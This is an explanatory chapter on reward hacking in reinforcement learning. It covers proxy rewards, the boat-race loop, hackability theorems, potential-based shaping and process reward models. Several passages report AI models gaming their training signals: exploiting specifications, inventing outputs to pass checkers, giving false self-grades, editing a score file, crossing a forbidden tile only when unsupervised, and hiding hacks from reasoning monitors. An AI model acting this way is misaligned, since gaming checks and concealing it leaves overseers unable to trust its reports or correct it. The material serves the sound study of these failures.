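A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that a designer uses in place of the wanted outcome, as the parcel robot's designer uses scans in place of deliveries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the proxies that developers use for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and its score is the reward. A cheaper variant takes the preferences from an AI judge, so the judge's blind spots end up in the reward. For mathematics and code, a program checks the final answer or runs tests, which is more objective but doesn't check how the model reached the answer. All of these proxies give the same score to some outputs that the designer would want to tell apart, such as a valid proof and a convincing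 but invalid one.

### The scanner shortcut

Suppose again that in cell 2 the robot can earn a reward of 1 by showing the scanner a loose label and keeping the parcel. The best available value in cell 2 then rises from 0.9 to 1, and the value of cell 1 rises from 0.81 to 0.9.

| Cell | Best value in scans, no shortcut | Best value in scans, with shortcut | Value in deliveries when the robot uses the shortcut |
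|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot could still deliver from cell 3, but it no longer goes there.

Q-learning credits the path to the shortcut in the same way as it credited the honest route, but slightly sooner. With α = 0.5, the value of showing the label rises to 0.5 the first time the robot does it. In the second episode, the value of the step from cell 1 to cell 2 rises to 0.225, whereas on the honest route it didn't rise until the third episode. That first step looks the same on both routes, so someone who watched only cell 1 would see the robot set off as usual, with a rising value estimate.

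If the trick works only some of the time and a failed attempt ends the episode with nothing, its value is its chance of success. The robot should then use it whenever that chance exceeds 90%. This calculation doesn't take the recipient into account.

### The boat race

The best-known real case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a learner they had trained on the game's score. Most players try to finish the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

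A simplified version shows when this pays. Suppose the boat can finish the race in 10 steps for 10 points, or circle forever and earn 1 point every 4 steps. The finish bonus comes with the tenth action, so its discounted value is 10γ⁹. The first point from circling comes with the fourth action, and the whole series adds up to

γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + … = γ³ / (1 − γ⁴)

| Discount factor | Circling forever | Finishing |
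|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 9.1 |

At γ = 0.99 the boat can collect far more than 10 points before discounting makes further points negligible. At γ = 0.9 the bonus is worth more than all the targets together. Below about 0.72, circling again earns more than finishing, because the finish is too far away to matter much and the first target is only four steps away. A lower discount factor therefore isn't always safer. With no discounting and a fixed time limit, circling earns more once the limit reaches 44 steps.

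### What backward credit does to the gap

These examples support the general argument that when the reward differs from the wanted outcome, passing credit backward carries that difference to earlier states but does not create or correct it. The argument has three steps.

1. We can split each reward R into two parts, R = W + D, where W is the reward the designer would have given with perfect information and D is the gap. Values are expected sums of discounted rewards, so under a given policy V_R = V_W + V_D in every state.
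2. The learner receives only R. TD learning, Monte Carlo returns, eligibility traces and hindsight methods differ in speed and noise, but when they work they all estimate the same V_R.
3. An accurate value therefore differs from the one the designer would want by exactly V_D, the discounted gap that lies ahead. If the policy never reaches a gap, the difference is 0. If it does, better estimation can't remove the difference.

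In the corridor, D is 1 for showing the label and 0 for everything else, assuming that every parcel scanned at the end of cell 3 is delivered. Suppose the robot shows the label on one in ten visits to cell 2 and otherwise carries on. Cell 2 is then worth 0.91 in scans and 0.81 in deliveries, a difference of 0.10. Cell 1 is worth 0.819 in scans and 0.729 in deliveries, a difference of 0.09. The difference is multiplied by γ when it is carried back one step, as any reward would be.

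But the split holds for only one policy at a time, and learning changes the policy. Once the robot has learned to show the label on every visit, the difference in cell 2 is 1 instead of 0.10. The reward function hasn't changed, but the robot now encounters the flaw in that function ten times as often. The most serious objection to treating credit assignment as neutral is that passing value back, although it doesn't create the flaw, encourages the learner to seek it out.

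Bad credit assignment can therefore protect the designer from reward hacks. A learner that can't pass credit back over several steps won't find a hack that takes several steps to set up, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' point about weaker algorithms. But it also wouldn't find good plans of that length.

In the boat race, the same points lead to finishing at one discount factor (γ) and to circling at another. Strictly, this difference comes from the learner's objective rather than from the way credit travels, because γ is part of the return. But developers often choose γ to make learning faster or steadier, and that choice can decide whether a hack earns a higher return than the wanted behavior. The average effect may be small. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the harm from pursuing a proxy too far grew with γ in randomly generated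 environments, but the correlation was only 0.07.

Neural networks can introduce another error because they spread value to similar-looking states. If a label trick works at one scanner, the robot may also hold up labels at scanners where the trick fails. The error is in the network's predictions of which actions produce scans, not in the reward, so further experience with scans can correct it.

A language model may also have learned during pretraining what its user wants. That knowledge affects which actions the model tries, but the update does not use it. If the model tries an exploit and the checker accepts it, the exploit becomes more probable.

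### When a proxy is safe

If learning will seek out flaws, it would help to know which proxies have none that matter. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

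J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Rewards are *hackable* if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy return can never lower the true return, and the rewards are *unhackable*. The earlier case, in which 7 in 10 scanned parcels arrive whatever the robot does, is unhackable because scans and deliveries rank all policies in the same order.

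The main example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room that the proxy counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would prefer the two rooms.

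A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room. If the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

The central theorem is much more restrictive. If the robot can choose at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank all policies in the same order and those in which one reward is the same for every policy. Even the proxy that left out the kitchen is then hackable. It gives 0.6 to a robot that cleans only the bedroom, on 60% of days, and 0.5 to one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on 50% of days. Their true returns are 0.6 and 1.5,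 so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Small changes in probability make such comparisons possible everywhere. If two policies are tied under the proxy but not under the true reward, a slight change to the worse one can put it ahead on the proxy while it stays behind on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem holds even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Restricting the learner to a finite list of policies helps, because for any such list whose policies don't all behave alike, some useful proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

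Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts a tiny disagreement as much as a disastrous one, and it counts policies that training would never find. It also treats high true reward with low proxy reward as a failure, though they point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. The theorem shows that almost no imperfect proxy comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training on one will usually go badly.

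### Why training first helps and then hurts

Optimizing a proxy often works well at first, but pushing further can reduce the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues studied this pattern, usually called Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated small grids, trees and random environments, gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more, and increased how strongly the policy favored the proxy. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell. That figure comes from random rewards in artificial environments, so it doesn't estimate how often rewards designed by people will fail.

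They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward defines a direction in which return rises fastest. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it hits a face, and then the policy has to move along that face.

Suppose the parcel robot divides a ten-hour shift between carrying parcels, showing loose labels and standing idle. An hour of carrying produces 10 scans and 10 deliveries, while an hour of showing labels produces 12 scans and no deliveries. The robot starts with one hour of carrying, one hour of showing labels and eight idle hours.

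| Stage of training | Hours carrying | Hours showing labels | Scans | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| No idle time left | 4.6 | 5.4 | 111 | 46 |
| Most scans possible | 0 | 10 | 120 | 0 |

At first, the quickest way for the robot to get more scans is to use its idle time for both labels and carrying, so deliveries rise too. Once it has no idle time left, it can get more scans only by spending carrying time on labels. It gives up all 46 deliveries to get the last 9 scans.

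The example also suggests when to stop training. Scans rise by about 15.6 per unit of change in the policy in the first stage, but by only 1.4 in the second. Karwowski and colleagues proved that training can stop safely when this rate falls below a threshold, provided the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. The threshold is sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible rate. Here the angle is 50 degrees and the threshold is 12, so training stops at 46 deliveries, when the idle time runs out and the rate drops to 1.4.

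In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time. But it guards against a drop in every possible true reward within the angle θ, including many that further training would have increased. It lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. A designer also has to know θ, which requires some knowledge of the true reward that the proxy was supposed to replace.

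### Proxies that correlate with the wanted outcome

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary behavior in mind, which the paper calls the *base policy*, and picks a measure that tends to accompany success under that behavior. The paper's definition requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

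In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The wanted outcome was short commutes, and the reward was average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps didn't move at all.

A correlation between the rewarded event and the wanted outcome gives little protection on its own. Suppose the base policy for the parcel robot only steps forward or waits. Every scan is then a delivery, so scans and deliveries correlate perfectly, but showing the label would still earn more reward. This doesn't appear in the data because the base policy never shows the label.

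Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the learner for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, the average over the new policy's visits of how many times more often it goes there than the base policy did, minus 1. Their theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

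The improvement in each reward is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and training improves the proxy by 1 standard deviation. If some action goes from 5% of the robot's time to 20%, χ² is 0.47 and the true reward must improve by at least 0.73. If it goes from 1% to 20%, χ² is 3.65 and the lower bound is −0.18, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. If the base policy never took the action, the theorem doesn't apply.

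The penalty was tested in five settings, including these four. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, and the glucose proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. In the tomato-watering grid, the agent could make all the plants appear watered by standing in a sprinkler. For the language model, a larger reward model was used in place of the true reward.

| Setting | True reward, base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with χ² penalty |
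|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone made things worse in every setting, and adding the penalty reversed this. These are median results for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength, though the penalty also worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

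Delay affects which kind of penalty works. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually penalize changes in the probabilities of actions. In the insulin simulator, these penalties failed to improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over many doses it moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the policy reaches detects the change in glucose.

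### Nine gridworlds for language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) examined the same problem in small text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017. Each grid has an *observed reward*, which training can use, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designer wanted. The two differ in five of the nine grids.

- In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a penalty for this only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always includes it.
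- In Boat Race, arrow tiles give reward for moving in the right direction, and the hidden reward measures progress around the track.
- In Tomato Watering, the agent can make dry plants look watered.
- In Safe Interruptibility, the agent should not avoid or disable an off-switch.
- In Sokoban, it should not push a box into a place from which it can't move it back.

In the other four environments, the reward matches the wanted outcome, and the difficulty is performing reliably. Island Navigation has dangerous water, Distributional Shift changes the layout, Friend and Foe contains other agents that may be hostile, and Whisky Gold has a drink that makes the agent's later moves mostly random.

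Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without any training on the grids. Two of them had these average scores:

| Grid | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |
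| Sokoban | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow. This repetition appeared in its written reasoning, but it continued anyway. The Qwen model completed laps. In Safe Interruptibility, the same model got a high hidden score because it mistook the off-switch for an item to collect and walked into it.

In the grids where the two rewards are the same, all four models came close to solving Island Navigation and Whisky Gold, and the best of them did well on Friend and Foe, but all four had negative average scores on Distributional Shift.

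The failures in this first test are doubtful examples of reward hacking, because the prompt gave the models the grid, their symbol and the four possible moves, but no goal and no reward to exploit. To check whether the missing goal explained the failures, Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps. Its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so the missing goal explained much of the problem, though the model still scored far below the Thinking model.

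The training experiments are better evidence because the observed reward shaped behavior in them. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the grids. On the Absent Supervisor grid, the two smallest models raised their observed reward sharply, while their hidden reward stayed near 0. The larger models did better on both measures, but a gap remained between the two rewards.

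| Grid and model size | Observed before | Hidden before | Observed after | Hidden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50.0 | −56.0 | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 | −62.5 | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24.2 | −23.1 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35.2 | −28.7 | about 22 | about 0 |

The first row describes two of three training runs because the third made little progress. The 14-billion runs on these two grids stopped before fully converging.

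Çağatan and Zhao emphasize that training created a gap between observed and hidden reward that the untrained models didn't have, but the hidden reward also rose a great deal. None of these four cases is reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, with the untrained model as the base policy. They look more like the first stage of the ten-hour shift, in which deliveries and the use of the label trick both rise.

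### Why finer credit did not help

GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit, so Çağatan and Zhao asked whether the models failed because training couldn't separate the bad steps from the good ones. They repeated the training on Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. The results were the same. Their explanation is that the models never tried the safe path, so GiGPO had nothing to compare the shortcut with. A capable model settles on an obvious way to get reward before it explores.

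That explanation fits Island Navigation. The observed reward there is also the wanted one, but the smaller models mistook the water for the goal and walked into it. Each step loses the agent 1 point, so dying quickly scored better than wandering for a long time, and training reinforced the quick deaths. If no run reaches the goal, comparing steps can't reveal the goal's value. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and scored close to the maximum.

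More exploration probably wouldn't have helped in Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is absent, the short route earns more observed reward than the detour, so a learner that had tried both would still choose it. The 14-billion-parameter model's results support this. Its observed reward was close to the estimated maximum of 40. In the original 2017 gridworld, the penalty is 30 points and the supervisor is present half the time. If those settings still apply, the model could not have scored so well while crossing the forbidden tile under supervision. It had apparently found the detour and used it only when the supervisor was present.

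Other attempted fixes support the same conclusion. Prompts that encouraged exploration made the models look around more at first, but the models switched to the shortcut once they found it. Letting the models see their last 10 steps instead of 2 made no difference. A small bonus for less predictable output also made no difference, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao blame coarse credit for part of the failure in Boat Race, but they didn't test GiGPO there. Judging by the scores, GiGPO would probably have had little difference in reward to learn from. The untrained Qwen model that completed laps earned an observed reward of 24.1, and the trained models earned about 22 by going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao estimate a maximum of about 50, but if ordinary laps earn only 24, the observed reward hardly favors them over going back and forth.

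### Exploits found by chance

In experiments presented in 2026, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues trained language models in four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole. The experiments, described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, show how a learner can come across an exploit that nobody pointed out.

- The models answered harmful and harmless prompts, and could tell from the writing style whether they were being tested.
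- They graded their own answers, with only occasional audits.
- They wrote summaries for a score based on overlapping words.
- They submitted code in a file that also contained an editable score.

The models learned to exploit all four. In the first two games, they found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it, and then used it more and more. In the summary game, the exploit earned a higher word-overlap score from the start.

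GRPO can quickly amplify an exploit that a model finds by chance. Suppose a model finds an exploit once in 100 attempts and otherwise fails. About 8% of groups of eight answers will then contain an exploit, and in a group with exactly one, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 while each failure gets −0.38. The rarer the success, the more strongly the update reinforces it. This is useful when the rare success is a real solution, but GRPO reinforces an exploit just as strongly if it earns the same reward.

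IBM Research argues that this risk is broader than reward hacking because it can arise even when the reward function is correctly specified. The self-grading game doesn't support this argument very well, because its reward function favors false claims. Suppose a claim to be right earns 1 point, an admission of error earns 0, and a false claim caught by an audit earns −1. If audits are random and cover 10% of answers, a false claim earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average. The rewarded event is a claim that survives the audit, while the wanted outcome is an honest grade. Admitting an error would earn more on average than a false claim if audits covered more than half the answers. The writing-style game is a better example of a flaw in the training data, because the data may never include the cases that would distinguish a model that behaves safely only on test-like prompts from a safe one.

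Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned one exploit often discovered others sooner, and that a student model trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more often. Because the models were also improving at their real tasks, a rising score could hide the cheating.

### Evidence from widely used models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested trained models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, the model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. According to the prompt, a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and invented a summary. In another, a customer service model had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but could score well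 by omitting the link when the customer was angry.

Every leading model tested exploited the specification in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These models date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

To find the effect of reinforcement learning, one study compared four open models before and after training for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others, which fits the training's heavy use of mathematics and code. But some of the earlier models couldn't complete the harder tasks at all, so part of the increase reflects greater ability to carry out an exploit. The comparison also doesn't isolate reinforcement learning in every case, because one of the four models had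 another kind of preference training as well.

Letting the models reason more raised the exploitation rate slightly, although every model had at least one setting where the rate fell. Telling the models not to use a particular exploit, or letting them report that they couldn't do the task, reduced the rate substantially but not to 0.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

A penalty for reward hacking is also a proxy if it depends on signs of hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, pressure against hacking applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. The wanted outcome was less hacking, but a model could also avoid the penalty by writing less about hacking.

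Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from 11 to 46. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect the model writing less about each hack, or less about hacks it didn't carry out.

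Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

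## Rewards for steps along the way

A reward at the end of a long task doesn't help a learner that never gets there. In a corridor of 100 cells, a robot that steps forward or back at random takes about 10,000 steps to reach the scanner for the first time, and until then it has no credit to pass back. Designers often speed up learning by adding smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping* after a method of training animals.

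The added rewards count toward the return like any others, so if the learner can earn more by collecting them than by finishing the task, training will teach it to collect them.

### A bonus for reaching cell 3

Suppose the designer pays the parcel robot a bonus b every time it enters cell 3, and the robot can now step back as well as forward. Starting in cell 2, a robot that delivers the parcel gets the bonus and then the reward for the scan, for a return of b + 0.9. A robot that steps back and forth between cells 2 and 3 gets the bonus on every second step:

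b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b / (1 − γ²) = b / 0.19

| Bonus | Return from delivering | Return from going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.58 |

Going back and forth yields a higher discounted return once the bonus exceeds about 0.21. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is only 0.02, because later bonuses are discounted less. The boat race had the same kind of loop, but here the designer created it while trying to help the learner.

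Q-learning can give credit to the backward step before the robot has ever reached the scanner. With a bonus of 0.3 and α = 0.5, the first entry into cell 3 raises the value of stepping forward from cell 2 to 0.15. If the robot then steps back, the error is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, so the value of stepping back rises to about 0.07.

Giving the bonus only the first time removes the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, warns that one-time bonuses can still change which route is best. Suppose cell 2 has a hatch through which the robot can deliver at once for a reward of 1. This is better than the longer route through cell 3, which is worth 0.9. A one-time bonus of 0.3 for entering cell 3 raises the value of the longer route to 1.2, so the robot stops using the hatch.

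### Riding in circles

In the best-known case of a shaping loop, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) used SARSA with eligibility traces to teach a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 meters away. The first experiments rewarded riding toward the goal but didn't penalize riding away from it. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

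Half of each circle brought the bicycle closer to the goal, and the other half carried no penalty. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a 20-meter radius earned the reward for 40 meters of progress. Twenty-five laps would earn as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the bicycle could keep circling. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got it to the goal.

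Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a soccer robot. If the robot is rewarded for reaching the ball as well as for scoring, the total reward for reaching the ball can exceed the reward for goals.

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's designers paid for progress but didn't charge for losing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to do both. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

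F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner in effect receives the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^{T−1}[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The last one disappears if the end state has a potential of 0. In a task that never ends, it shrinks toward 0 because γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The shaped return from s₀ is therefore the original return minus Φ(s₀), whatever the learner does along the way. Averaging over all possible runs gives

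Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state, so the best action stays the best. This is true for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, as Klassen points out.

In the corridor, let cell 3 have a potential of 0.3 and everything else, including the end state, a potential of 0.

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
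|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 |
| Cell 3 back to cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Cell 3 to the scanner | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

A round trip from cell 2 now earns 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0. Delivering from cell 2 earns 0.27 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop doesn't always earn exactly zero. A round trip that starts in cell 3 earns −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.27 = −0.057. But a robot that repeats this trip forever collects a total of −0.3 from the shaping, the same as one that goes straight to the scanner, so neither gains an advantage.

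The discount in the formula matters because without it, the robot can gain reward by going back and forth. If the designer gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learner discounts by 0.9, each round trip from cell 2 yields a small net gain, because the robot loses the potential one step after receiving it, and the later loss is discounted. This does no harm when cell 3's potential is 0.3, but if it were above 2.1, going back and forth would again beat delivering.

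Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, potential-based rewards are the only added rewards of this kind that leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Others may still be harmless in a particular task.

### Choosing a potential

A good potential is an estimate of the state's value. If Φ is exactly the value under the best policy, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the corridor, every forward step has a shaped reward of 0, and waiting has a shaped reward of −0.081, −0.09 or −0.1, depending on the state. These shaped rewards equal the advantages of the two actions. The robot can learn which action is better from the next reward alone, so credit doesn't have to travel back.

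A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train the robot, so the potentials used in practice are rough estimates of them. On a grid where the learner lost 1 point per step and moves went as intended 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. On another grid, the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each completed part of the task. The state recorded which flags had been collected, so the learner couldn't earn the same increase twice.

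A potential can also be wrong without permanently misleading the learner. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping a Q-learner with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its starting values for every action in s. Given the same experience, the shaped learner and the one with adjusted starting values make the same corrections and have the same preferences among actions. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that the learner can correct with experience. A plain bonus is part of the quantity the learner is estimating, so more experience reinforces its effect instead of correcting it.

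Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal can still grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The proof covers only learners that store values in a table, and Bahrpeyma advises against assuming that the same equivalence holds for neural networks.

### What the theorem doesn't protect

The potential of an end state must be 0, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Suppose the robot can also end the episode by parking in a bay next to cell 2. Parking has no reward of its own, but the designer gives the bay a potential of 2. Parking then earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, twice as much as delivering, because the episode ends before a later step can subtract the bay's potential.

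Designers may also want to improve the potential Φ during training. The 2026 paper on vision-language models relies on a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, which preserves the guarantee when Φ changes. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. These claims are compatible because the 2012 theorem requires that the potential subtracted when the learner leaves a state be the same one used when it arrived. Suppose the robot gets 0.27 for entering cell 3, and the designer then lowers the cell's potential from 0.3 to 0.1. If only 0.1 is subtracted on exit, which discounting reduces to 0.09, the robot makes a net gain of 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.18 per round trip. This mismatch is easy to introduce when training on stored steps.

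Many practical shaping rewards don't have the potential-based form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gives Text2Reward and Eureka as examples, two systems in which a language model writes the reward function. If the model specifies the reward incorrectly, these extra rewards can change which policy is best, and the paper cites experiments in which they did.

Even when all the theorem's conditions hold, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, including any flaws in that reward. Showing the loose label in cell 2 still earns 1 and delivering still earns 0.9, with or without the potential at cell 3, and no choice of potential can reverse that order. A plain bonus of 0.15 for every entry into cell 3 does reverse it by raising delivery to 1.05, and is too small to make going back and forth worthwhile. A designer who knows about a flaw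 may therefore want a reward that changes the best policy. Potential-based shaping suits a designer who trusts the original reward and only wants faster learning.

### Process reward models

For language models, the added rewards can come from a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each step of an answer. For example, PRM800K is a data set of mathematical solutions whose steps people marked as right or wrong. Developers train PRMs on it to predict such marks for new solutions.

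*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes PRMs that score whether a step is correct from PRMs that estimate the chance that a partial answer will end in success, which is a value. Adding up values rewards the model being trained for staying in a promising position, like the bonus for cell 3. An answer that stays at an 80% chance of success for ten steps would collect 8 points, even if nine of those steps repeated the first.

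Adding up correctness scores has a related weakness, because a step can be correct without making progress. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to critique answers, with a process reward based on how well its critiques matched human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

### Sum or minimum

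Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main cause of such hacking is the way training combines the scores. If the steps of an answer have scores r_1 to r_n, the usual return for step t is the sum r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−t} r_n. They replace this sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in the answer, then

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w

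The idea comes from a common way of choosing among finished answers, which judges each answer by its weakest step. Steps after the weakest one get no credit or blame because they don't affect the minimum. In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, then adds the results as usual, which gives nearly the same return as taking the minimum.

One of the paper's training examples shows the difference. The model wrote a nine-step answer, planning the solution in the first three steps and making mistakes as it carried out the plan in the other six. The sum column below comes from the paper, which used γ = 1 and left out the baseline. The other figures are derived from that column.

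| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 5, first negative score | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 7, lowest score | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 9, last step | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

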